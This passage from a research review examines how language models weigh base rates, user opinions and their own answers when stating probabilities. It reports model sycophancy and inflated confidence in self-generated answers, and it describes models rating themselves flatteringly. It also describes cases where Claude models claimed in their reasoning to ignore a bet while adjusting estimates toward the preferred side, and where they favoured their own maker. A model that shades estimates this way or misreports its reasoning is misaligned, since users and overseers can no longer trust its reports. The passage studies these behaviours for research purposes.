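The later rise in the average estimate is more informative because the debate can't justify it. A debater may have good reason to raise its estimate after a strong exchange, but its opponent should then lower its own by as much. By the second bet, each model had read the opponent's opening speech and written a reply, and the average had risen by 5.8 points. The last round added only 1.3 points, which could be chance.

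In log-odds, the estimates drifted about half as far as in the debates where the models had not been given the 50% figure, so the figure had some influence but did not prevent the drift. One possible cause is neglect, with the models giving the figure less weight as the debate grew longer. Another is motive, because the prompt gave each model a side to argue and told it to win. Having a third model read the same transcript without taking a side would help distinguish the two. If its estimates also favoured whichever debater it read last, the cause would be how models weigh recent text.

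Prasad and Nguyen also ran a version without the 50% figure in which each model could see its opponent's bets, which might have changed its motive. The average opening bet was 63.5%, almost the same as when bets were private. The models were apparently not raising their bets to impress an opponent, but the result is little evidence about whether they had learned a habit of betting high from pleasing users or graders.

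### Failures that barely lowered the estimate

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let models learn a base rate from experience. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt.

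Barkan and colleagues collected 271 tasks that every model in the original group could solve and 193 that none could. They built all 512 possible nine-step sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each new contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. The prompt did not include this figure, so the model could only infer it from its results, and it saw results only for contracts it had accepted.

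Every model's average prediction stayed above 50% to the end. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and it kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat but became far more selective. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of its offers, the ideal rate. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

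A model that estimates above 50% may still be using the base rate. Suppose a model starts out believing that it solves 90% of such tasks, and gives this belief as much weight as eight past attempts. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should be 70%. A prediction that hardly moves, as in GPT-4.1, is harder to justify this way.

Sonnet 3.5's decisions changed much more than its stated estimates, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. A model that only maximised expected profit would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. A risk-averse model would require a higher chance. For example, a model that has earned nothing so far and accepts only above 80% behaves as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as winning one is good. If many of its estimates lie just above that threshold, a small drop in them will turn many acceptances into refusals.

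The failures may instead have lowered an internal estimate that the model doesn't state. Suppose Sonnet 3.5 writes 80% when its internal estimate is 50%, and it decides solely by expected profit. It would then also accept only when it writes more than 80%, and an observer who took the stated figures as its actual estimates would call it risk-averse.

Barkan and colleagues discuss this possibility and point out that the stated estimates predict the decisions very well. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if a model inflates all its estimates while preserving their order, a threshold on the inflated scale will predict its decisions just as well.

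If risk aversion is stable, the threshold should depend only on how much money the model has. If the model instead registers failures but doesn't reflect them in its stated confidence, the threshold should rise as failures accumulate, because a stated 80% would stand for a lower internal estimate. Barkan and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each level of profit or loss. Most models had lower thresholds, meaning they were less risk-averse, once they had lost more than $2. This favours the risk-aversion account, although profit is only a rough guide to the number of failures. A better test would compare a model's threshold at the same profit after different numbers of failures, such as zero profit at the start and zero profit after two successes and two failures.

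The prompt may have caused some of the caution. Its instructions were to decline any contract on which the model was "not confident" and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Following these instructions leads to a high threshold, whether or not the model is averse to losses. The role of motive is also hard to assess, because payments depended on the decision and the code. A high estimate therefore earned the model nothing, and the experimenters did not vary this.

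Barkan and colleagues also ran two experiments without a base rate in the prompt. In one, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, despite a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. In the other, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every step. The experimenters told them in the prompt that they were being judged on the accuracy of their estimates and not on their success at the task. The Claude Sonnet models still became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. As in the debates, estimates tended to rise as more of the model's own work appeared in the prompt.

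### The same estimate with different evidence behind it

The debates showed that a model can state the right figure and then fail to stick to it. In November 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues measured this directly in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They distinguish the content of a belief (what it predicts now) from its weight (how much new evidence is needed to change it).

If a coin's bias is completely unknown at first, the estimated chance of heads is 50% after either one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40. Another head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%, because the second belief has much more weight despite having the same content.

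Li and colleagues gave models evidence about a coin in several forms, including a full record of the tosses, a summary of the counts and a rate reported by a source. They then added the same new tosses, usually 16, to each prompt. If the old evidence influenced the final estimate twice as much as 16 new tosses did, they counted it as worth 32 tosses. This weight is a number of tosses, unlike w in the log-odds equation.

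A record of 64 coin tosses and a summary of the same tosses should both count as 64 tosses of evidence. Nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters treated the record as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen3.5-397B treated the same summary as 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and as 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

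The form of the evidence also affected what the models believed. In the three smallest models, estimates followed stated counts and rates fairly well but hardly followed a full record, at least when the question asked about the next hundred tosses. This may help explain the contract experiment, where past successes and failures appeared as a record and the only running summary was the model's total profit. Barkan and colleagues tested different and often larger models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Adding a sentence such as "You have solved 4 of 8 tasks" to the prompt would test this explanation.

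Counting made a large difference. When three of the larger models reasoned before they answered, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or as a record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

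Li and colleagues propose that models reweigh the evidence behind a belief from the text each time, rather than keeping a count of it. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models, adding a chosen direction to their activations, to give them the prediction that a record of tosses would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A 27-billion-parameter model with a different architecture kept the steered prediction about as well as an unsteered one, so the explanation may not hold for every design.

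On this account, the debaters' estimates could drift without a motive. The statement "Your chance is 50%" is clear, but there is no record behind it for the model to reread, and the speeches soon outweigh it. However, the account doesn't explain why the estimates drifted upwards. A belief with little weight should be easy to move in either direction, and a fair reading of both sides would have left the average unchanged.

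### When low weight may itself be motivated

Nobody gains if a coin lands heads or if Jason teaches computer science, so the low weights in those experiments are good evidence of neglect without a motive. But a motive can also cause neglect, and an experiment that changes only the base rate cannot detect that cause.

Social norms are one possible motive. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was the doctor and which was the nurse. They then told the models that one of the workers had performed surgery. The models' estimates were close to those given by Bayes' rule. Yet the models condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, more strongly than human participants did.

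The first half of this result is weak evidence about whether the models use base rates, because in at least 99% of trials they estimate that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. On that estimate, a person who performs surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. But the condemnation suggests that the models treat some uses of base rates as objectionable, and a model might avoid such uses in its own answers when the association is more obvious.

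*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* hints that a model may leave evidence unused even when it is able to use it. The study's prompts describe a person who reports on a chip. Some answers are exactly 50%, which the study counts as declining to judge. A pilot added a sentence warning that hedging towards 50% would lose points. In one session, where the description said that the person was Black, the warning moved an answer from 50% to 100%. If the model had been unable to use the evidence, the warning should not have helped. But this was a single session, and the warning may have just told the model what kind of answer to give.

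The contract experiment could test for the same thing in estimates of success. The experimenter would show a model, for example, two successes and six failures, and describe them either as the model's own record or as that of another contractor with the same success rate. A second pair of prompts would reverse the numbers. A model that is bad at using records should underweight successes as much as failures, regardless of whose they are. If a model discounts only its own failures, the neglect is probably motivated.

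## Do estimates rise to please the user or to defend the model's own answer?

A researcher can test for a motive by holding the question and the evidence fixed and changing who proposed the answer, what the user hopes for or how sure the user sounds. If the estimate changes, m in the log-odds equation may be above 0. The result is hard to interpret, though, because an opinion can itself be evidence.

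Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, were the first to study how sycophancy affects a model's uncertainty estimates. They gave five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B, factual and reasoning questions, as well as unfinished conversations whose outcome the model had to predict, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. In some prompts, a simulated user suggested a right or wrong answer and either claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure of it or gave no figure.

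Wrong suggestions with no stated confidence lowered accuracy by 21 to 45 percentage points on the conversations and by 7 to 20 points on the questions. The user's level of confidence made much less difference. On the conversations, a wrong suggestion lowered Qwen2 72B's accuracy by 20 points when the user was 80% sure and by 17 points when the user was 20% sure. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell by 42 points in both cases. Taken literally, 20% confidence that a deal will happen means the user thinks it probably won't, so the model should have moved in the other direction. These models seem to have followed the suggestion and largely ignored the stated confidence, which looks like both deference and context neglect.

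### What SyRoUP corrects

Sicilia and colleagues also asked whether suggestions make it harder to predict when a model is wrong. They took a raw signal Z, either the confidence the model stated or its token probability, and turned it into a probability of being right with Platt scaling, a standard correction:

logit(P) = αZ + β

α and β were fitted to cases with known outcomes. On the conversations, suggestions improved the Brier score by 0.07 to 0.10 when all of them were wrong and by 0.12 to 0.13 when all were right.

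These Brier scores are not evidence that sycophancy improves calibration. Suggestions that are all wrong or all right push accuracy towards an extreme, which by itself makes errors easier to predict. For example, an estimator that always states the success rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 60%, 0.16 when p is 20% and 0.09 when p is 90%. The scaling also removes any general inflation from the signal, so the scores can't show whether the model's stated confidence was too high.

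Their method, SyRoUP, gives each kind of user behaviour its own correction:

logit(P) = αZ + β + γₖ + δₖZ

Here, k indicates whether the user made no suggestion, a suggestion without a confidence figure, a low-confidence suggestion or a high-confidence one. When simulated users were right as often as their stated confidence implied, SyRoUP applied to token probabilities explained 5.0% of the variance in correctness on the conversations. Ordinary Platt scaling scored −0.6%, slightly worse than always stating the average accuracy. When users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, SyRoUP explained only 0.2%, and it did worse than ordinary scaling when applied to the model's stated confidence.

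Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the information in the user's confidence. SyRoUP does not change the model's own answer or stated estimate, so it corrects for sycophancy without testing what causes it.

### A user's opinion is also evidence

*BASIL* separates deference from reasonable updating by adding a third party. The model estimates a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named person's opinion, then with the same opinion in the user's voice ("I believe"). If the model treats opinions purely as evidence, and the user is no better informed than the other person, the last two estimates should agree. These are the shifts in log-odds:

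| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Attributing it to the user instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

From a starting point of 50%, a shift of 1.16 raises an estimate to 76%, and a shift of 0.08 raises it to 52%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total shift would have happened whoever held the opinion. The two Llama models shifted toward the user's opinion but not the third party's, which is hard to defend as updating on evidence. However, the size of the effect is unstable. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question, the user effect in Llama 3.2 1B fell to 0.35.

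Deference can also hide underreaction to evidence. When GPT-4o-mini's estimate was higher than Bayes' rule implied from its own figures, adding the user's opinion increased the error by about 0.10. When the estimate was too low, adding the opinion reduced the error by about the same amount.

More recent models also update on claims from many sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but most often, by a wide margin, when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers,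 models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

They also varied the audience, which is a more direct test of motive. In one prompt they told the model that the user would see its answer and might reply, and in another that only an independent grader would see it. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief moved the answers by about the same amount in both conditions, although a separate check showed that the models understood who the audience was.

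This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to win approval in that conversation. It doesn't rule out that training rewarded agreement and left a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching. Shapira and colleagues measured which answer a model chose rather than how confident it said it was, so the result may not apply to stated confidence.

Some researchers argue that sycophancy is a fault in the general process of using context, in which models give too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion. This would make it nearly the opposite of context neglect. Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and a reliable source's in 27%, while Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. In two small open models, zeroing 1,000 weights that supported deference to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. Removing sycophancy from a model could therefore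 make it neglect base rates more, so researchers who try this should measure w before and after.

### How closely models follow the user's stance

Most users read a model's prose and never see a probability. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how much the support expressed in that prose changes with the user's apparent belief. They wrote 349 factual propositions and had language models generate about 32 prompts for each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Other models then judged how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. The Pander Score is the slope from regressing the reply's log-odds on the prompt's log-odds, multiplied by 100. The regression includes a separate constant for each proposition to account for how plausible the claim is to begin with.

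A score of 28 means the reply moves 28% as far as the user does. For example, a model that expresses 40% confidence in a claim to a user who sounds 20% sure of it would express 59% to a user who sounds 80% sure. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, the highest among flagship models in August 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

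Botas and colleagues chose questions on which a user is very unlikely to know something the model doesn't, so that the score wouldn't count reasonable updating. They also had the prompts written without new evidence and discarded any in which a judge found some. This works well for a question like whether social media harms teenagers but would work badly for questions about a user's own code, which the user may have tested.

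Every model's score rose when the prompt assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a report based on it. Fable 5 went from 1 to 19 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 16 to 65. Following an instruction can be reasonable even when its premise is doubtful, so Botas and colleagues kept only prompts for which two judges agreed that the truth mattered. The increase is worrying for overconfidence because agents mostly receive tasks. A model that would question a patch when asked about it may still state in release notes that the patch works.

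The ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores. Task scores were 6 to 34 points higher with GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge than with Gemini 3 Flash. A low score also doesn't prove good judgement, since a model whose judgements never changed would score zero.

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) ask for one-word answers so that they don't need judges. They add a sentence that nudges the model towards an answer ("It's certainly A") or a matching sentence that nudges it away ("It's certainly not A"). The score S is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more often the model gives that answer after the first sentence than after the second, so an S of 0.3 means about twice as often.

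S was mostly positive across six models and three sets of moral, preference and debate questions. On moral judgements, it averaged 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (about 3.3 times as often) and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 1.3 times). It generally rose with the certainty of the wording. When nudges to Mistral on moral judgements began with "Consider that", S was 0.27 with "maybe", 0.51 with "probably" and 0.64 with "certainly". Questions such as "Isn't it certainly A?" had much less effect in some models. An instruction not to be sycophantic reduced S in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout.

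Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a sentence like this contains no new facts, so any shift must come from social pressure. That seems too strong, because people who say they are certain are often more likely to be right than people who say "maybe". Sicilia and colleagues' experiment with simulated users shows how useful that information can be. The argument is more convincing for Bhalla and Gligorić's contested questions, where one anonymous user's certainty is very weak evidence. Both prompts in each of their matched pairs contain nearly the same amount of extra text, so the mere presence of an added sentence can't explain the difference in results.

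### More confidence in its own answer than in the user's

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026) found that models were less confident in an answer from the user than in the same answer presented as their own. If pleasing the user were the main cause of overconfidence, models should be at least as confident in the user's answer. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. They placed each answer option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right.

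Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the gap in favour of the model's "own" answer ownership bias. It averaged 15.8 percentage points when they measured the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 when it picked a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The gap varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points with the three methods. On mathematics problems, common misconceptions and open-ended questions, the six models' average gaps were between 7.5 and 20 points.

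Ownership accounts for only part of the overconfidence. Each question had four options and one right answer, so 25% of the answers were right. When the models gave percentages, their average confidence was about 79% for answers in the assistant's turn and about 61% for answers in the user's turn.

If the models were deferring to the user, they would be more confident in answers the user presented than in their own. The experiment found the opposite, so something else must raise confidence in the model's own answers. But the experiment is a weak test of deference. The user's message presented a question "with answer" and never endorsed the answer, so there was little opinion to defer to. Reward-driven optimism also remains possible, because a user who asks an assistant whether its answer is correct probably hopes that it is, and training may have rewarded reassurance.

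### Why would a model favour its own answer?

The model may be reasoning sensibly from the false premise that it chose the answer itself. The researchers had planted the answers, and only 25% of them were right. When these six models chose freely, they were right on 58% to 83% of the questions, so a model that takes a planted answer for its own choice has good reason to be more than 25% confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model assumes it would not have given the answer unless it had been confident.

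In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with answers the model had actually given. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then answered the same question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and in some prompts with advice from another model. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence in that answer, measured from token probabilities, by 21 points. Without advice, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the answer was hidden, but was 21 points too high when the answer was visible.

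Gemma had answered in one step, so the second prompt left out no intermediate steps. Showing Gemma the answer added no information it couldn't have recomputed, so the extra confidence was unjustified. Reasoning models may differ because their answers can reflect many intermediate steps that are no longer in the prompt.

Another possibility is that models try to stay consistent with their own text. Gemma changed its answer in 13% of cases when it could see it and in 33% when it couldn't. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, the corresponding figures were 33% and 31%, so the effect vanished. A good reasoner would give more weight to another model's answer, which is some evidence, than to a repeat of its own, which adds none. Gemma probably wasn't just copying the visible answer, since it replaced a wrong one 75% of the time in a trivial task about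 even numbers.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that when Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, it reacted to opposing advice 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule required, but to supporting advice only 1.1 times as strongly. Sycophancy in the usual sense should make the model overreact to both. They conclude that there are two separate mechanisms, one that makes the model favour its own answer when it can see it and one that makes it overreact to contradiction.

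Learned assistant style could produce the same consistency even if the model has no drive to defend its answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 open models that did not use extended reasoning, accuracy averaged 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was the model's own. Tsui traces this to the example conversations used in post-training. The median number of correction words per example, such as "wait" or "however", was zero in five datasets for ordinary assistants, compared with 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models.

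Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the gap by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. The models could evidently recognise the errors, so they had probably learned that an assistant doesn't contradict itself. However, Tsui measured corrections, not confidence, and the error's position in the conversation always changed along with the speaker.

A model may also have a favourable view of itself that doesn't depend on the text in its context. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent, by 0.15 on average, and higher scores for themselves on a capability test. There was no such difference on a measure where neither a high nor a low score is more flattering. The models' predictions about the generic agent matched their own behaviour at least as accurately as their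 predictions about themselves. Because the differences follow what is flattering, they look more like the result of a motive than a failure to use information. But the researchers added this analysis after seeing their results, so it needs a new test.

These explanations may all be partly true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, but they moved the answer between speakers only in the tuned models, so it is unclear whether post-training creates ownership bias. A useful next step would be to tell the model that the answer in its turn was picked at random. Any gap caused by trust in its own choice should then disappear, while one caused by a learned style might well remain. The question should also be worded the same way in both conditions, because the original prompts used "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

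### Controls for a prompt that adds a motive

Adding "I hope it works" to a prompt also adds text, and that text may draw attention away from the base rate. Suppose that 10% of patches work and the evidence has an LR of 2, so the right answer is 18%. If any extra sentence halves the weight on the base rate, the estimate rises to 40%, and a researcher who compares only the prompts with and without the hopeful sentence will wrongly diagnose a motive. Two more prompts expose the mistake:

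| Sentence added to the prompt | If extra text distracts from the base rate | If the model wants to please (m = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| A neutral sentence of the same length | 40% | 18% |
| "I hope it works" | 40% | 34% |
| "I hope it fails" | 40% | 9% |

Half the log-odds difference between the last two rows gives m, provided that the two hopes shift the estimate by equal amounts in opposite directions. The neutral sentence shows the effect of extra text alone. Repeating all four prompts with a high base rate gives a further check, because distraction would then lower the estimate while a hopeful user would still raise it. The added sentence should stay in the same place in every prompt, since moving it could make the base rate more or less prominent.

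For opinions, the experimenter can extend *BASIL*'s comparison by giving the user and the third party the same track record. If each has judged 70% of similar patches correctly, with the same accuracy on good and bad ones, an opinion from either has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. Any remaining difference must come from the user's role. Hopes need less correction than opinions, but most of these experiments varied the user's beliefs rather than their hopes.

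## What do experiments find when they vary both information and motive?

Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, varied both a hope and a stated probability in prompts to four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. They wanted to know whether models can imitate wishful thinking, so in most prompts the model had to play the person who had the hope.

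Each prompt asked for the probability of an event: drawing a blue ball from an urn, a hurricane hitting Florida, or a team winning at American football or at Quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. The prompt also stated a probability of 25%, 50% or 75% and attributed it to 100 or 10,000 simulated trials. The outcome ranged from very bad to very good in five steps. For example, a blue ball might cost a game-show contestant $10,000 or win them that amount. The prompt either set no role, told the model to imagine itself in the situation, or gave it a character such as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional from Florida. That makes 360 combinations, and the researchers collected ten answers to each.

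### A wish added to a stated probability

In most conditions the models repeated the stated probability, whatever the character stood to gain. Only two cases showed clear wishful thinking, with higher estimates for a wanted outcome and lower ones for an unwanted outcome. Both involved sport and a named character. With a stated probability of 50%, Sonnet 3.7 put a football team's chance at 66.5% when it played a die-hard fan and at 40% when it played a fan of the opponents. DeepSeek V3 did much the same for Quidditch:

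| Stated chance that the Griffins win | Estimate as a Griffins fan | Estimate as a fan of the other team |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 33% |
| 75% | 82.5% | 26% |

When DeepSeek played a Griffins fan, its log-odds rose by 0.69, 0.51 and 0.45 in the three rows. The same answers give a w of 0.89, so the model still gave the stated probability nearly full weight. In the log-odds equation, this is close to a pure case of m above 0.

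The 26% in the last row is a shift of 2.1 in log-odds, three times the next largest. Confusion about which team the 75% referred to seems a more likely cause than an unusually strong wish.

No model responded to the number of trials. If a wish acted like a weak prior belief, a larger sample should have outweighed it. Suppose a fan's enthusiasm counts as 50 extra wins. It would raise an estimate based on 50 wins in 100 trials from 50% to 67%, but would raise one based on 5,000 wins in 10,000 trials to only 50.2%. Sonnet and DeepSeek made about the same adjustment in both cases.

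This is weak evidence of context neglect, though. Running a football simulator ten thousand times gives a precise estimate of what it predicts, but doesn't show whether its predictions are accurate. A model with no preferred outcome should answer roughly 50% after either number of trials, so repeating the figure was not a mistake. The contrast in trial numbers may also have been smaller than intended, because the main text gives 100 and 10,000 trials while the appendix lists numbers from 100 to 2,000.

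### Why a role-played wish is weak evidence

A model that answers 66.5% while playing a die-hard fan may be following the prompt correctly. Fans do overrate their teams, and the prompt asked for the fan's perspective. The answer could combine an unbiased estimate of 50% with a fair guess at how far a fan would exaggerate. One way to test this is to ask the model for its own estimate after it has answered in character. If that estimate were 50%, the wishful thinking would be part of the role.

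A second experiment makes this reading more likely. Yongsatianchot and Marsella used the urn task again, where the first experiment had found no wishful thinking, and tested ten models with a stated probability of 50%. In some prompts, they told the model to let the character's emotions guide it and added that the character felt "really hopeful about the outcome". Claude Opus 3 then estimated the chance of a blue ball at 65.7% when blue was very desirable and 35.5% when it was very undesirable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were 61.5% and 38.5%. But Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 also gave estimates above 50% in a practice round, where no money was at stake and there was nothing to wish for, so they were presumably responding to the word "hopeful".

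The many null results are also weak evidence that models lack motives, since neither GPT-4o nor its user gains anything if the Sharks win. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) has a similar limitation. It repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models that had no assigned persona, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. This result rules out the possibility that the models simply copy human partisanship, but a model could still have learned to prefer estimates that graders reward.

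### A motive without a role

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested something closer to a motive of the model's own. In one task, they asked models to estimate quantities that nobody knows, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet with a friend would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Half the prompts swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would send the money to the good cause half the time.

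Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave figures on the good side of the bet about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. The Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet, while revising the figure until it fell on the good side. Because the causes swapped sides, a general tendency to give high numbers can't explain the result.

Deference to the user might explain part of the preference for the good cause, since most users would share that preference. One Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that the user wants the good donation. Betley and colleagues tested this by letting the estimate decide only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause, so some deference is likely, at least in those models.

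In a second task, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. This task controlled for the user's hopes better than the first, because the user had the same reason to hope for a low figure whichever company the prompt named. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

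Some models had partly read the question as one about the company's own prospects, which would justify a difference. That reading doesn't explain the result on a related question, where Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic even though the company appeared only as a tag at the end of a tweet. The effects were small, but they show that a model's estimates can follow a preference that neither the user nor an assigned character supplied. None of these tasks varied a base rate, so they can't be used to estimate w, and none concerned the model's chance of success at its own work.

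### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a general tilt towards good outcomes. They gave 16 models from eight providers 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, health habits and similar matters. For each scenario, a model estimated the probability of success and, in a separate prompt, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. The score is called Skew:

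Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 put the chance of passing at 72% and the chance of not passing at 20%. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so Skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which counts as pessimistic. Over all 60 scenarios, GPT-5.4's average Skew was +10.0.

By this measure, fourteen models were optimistic, from Gemini 3.1 Pro at +4.2 to GLM-4.7-flash at +16.6. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. Cho and Koshiyama also found that whether post-training raised or lowered the score depended on the model family.

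### Why a positive Skew need not mean optimism

The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100. It measures how far the two estimates together exceed 100%, and it treats them identically. If the true chance of success is 60%, a consistent optimist might answer 75% for success and 25% for failure, and would get a Skew of 0. A model that answered 60% and 55% would get +15 and count as optimistic, although its only mistake was to overestimate the chance of failure.

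Cho and Koshiyama published the two halves of the score for six models, from a smaller set of runs:

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

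GPT-5.4-mini gave high probabilities to both success and failure. Simple optimism would mean overrating success and underrating failure, so this pattern is something else. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this and call it joint inflation, but they still include the model among the fourteen they classify as optimistic. That group also includes GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though on average they rated failure as more likely than success. Nobody knows the true probabilities in these scenarios, so the averages can't show which models were too hopeful either.

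In the log-odds equation, a wish for success adds m when the question is about success and subtracts m when it is about failure, so the two estimates still add up to 100% and Skew stays at 0. Ignoring a base rate in both answers also leaves the sum at 100%. But a habit of giving a high probability to whatever outcome is named in the question adds c both times, which raises Skew. A positive Skew is therefore evidence of this habit, but little evidence for or against motive or base-rate neglect.

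The habit can still make a model overconfident. Users usually ask whether a patch will work, not whether it will fail, so they would see only the inflated estimate of success. Asking both questions is an easy check. If a model gives 75% for "works" and 50% for "doesn't work", the estimates add up to 125%, and at least 25 points of inflation have nothing to do with a motive to predict success.

Grammar may also contribute. The benchmark's questions use a positive phrase for success ("passes the exam") and a negation for failure ("does not pass the exam"). *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models' errors in judging probability words depend on whether the wording is positive or negative, regardless of whether the event is desirable. That study tested words like "unlikely" rather than questions containing "not", so the same bias may not apply here. A fair test would include scenarios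 where the negated outcome is the good one, such as a patient who does not fall ill.

### What the interventions changed

Cho and Koshiyama also changed the information in the prompts. On 15 items that stated or implied the answer, the average offset was 0.00 in every model. These items included the chance of admission given a 25% admission rate, the chance that a playing card is a heart, and the chance that a die shows more than four. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that bias appears when a model has to construct a probability, but not when it can retrieve one.

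These items mainly test reading and simple arithmetic. They also use different scenarios from the main 60, so the two sets differ in more than whether a base rate is given. A model that ignored base rates whenever it had other evidence would still get them all right, just as GPT-4o gave the correct share of computer scientists when it had no useful description of the person. Adding a pass rate to the exam scenario would be more informative, because the model would have to combine the rate with the student's attendance and weak topics.

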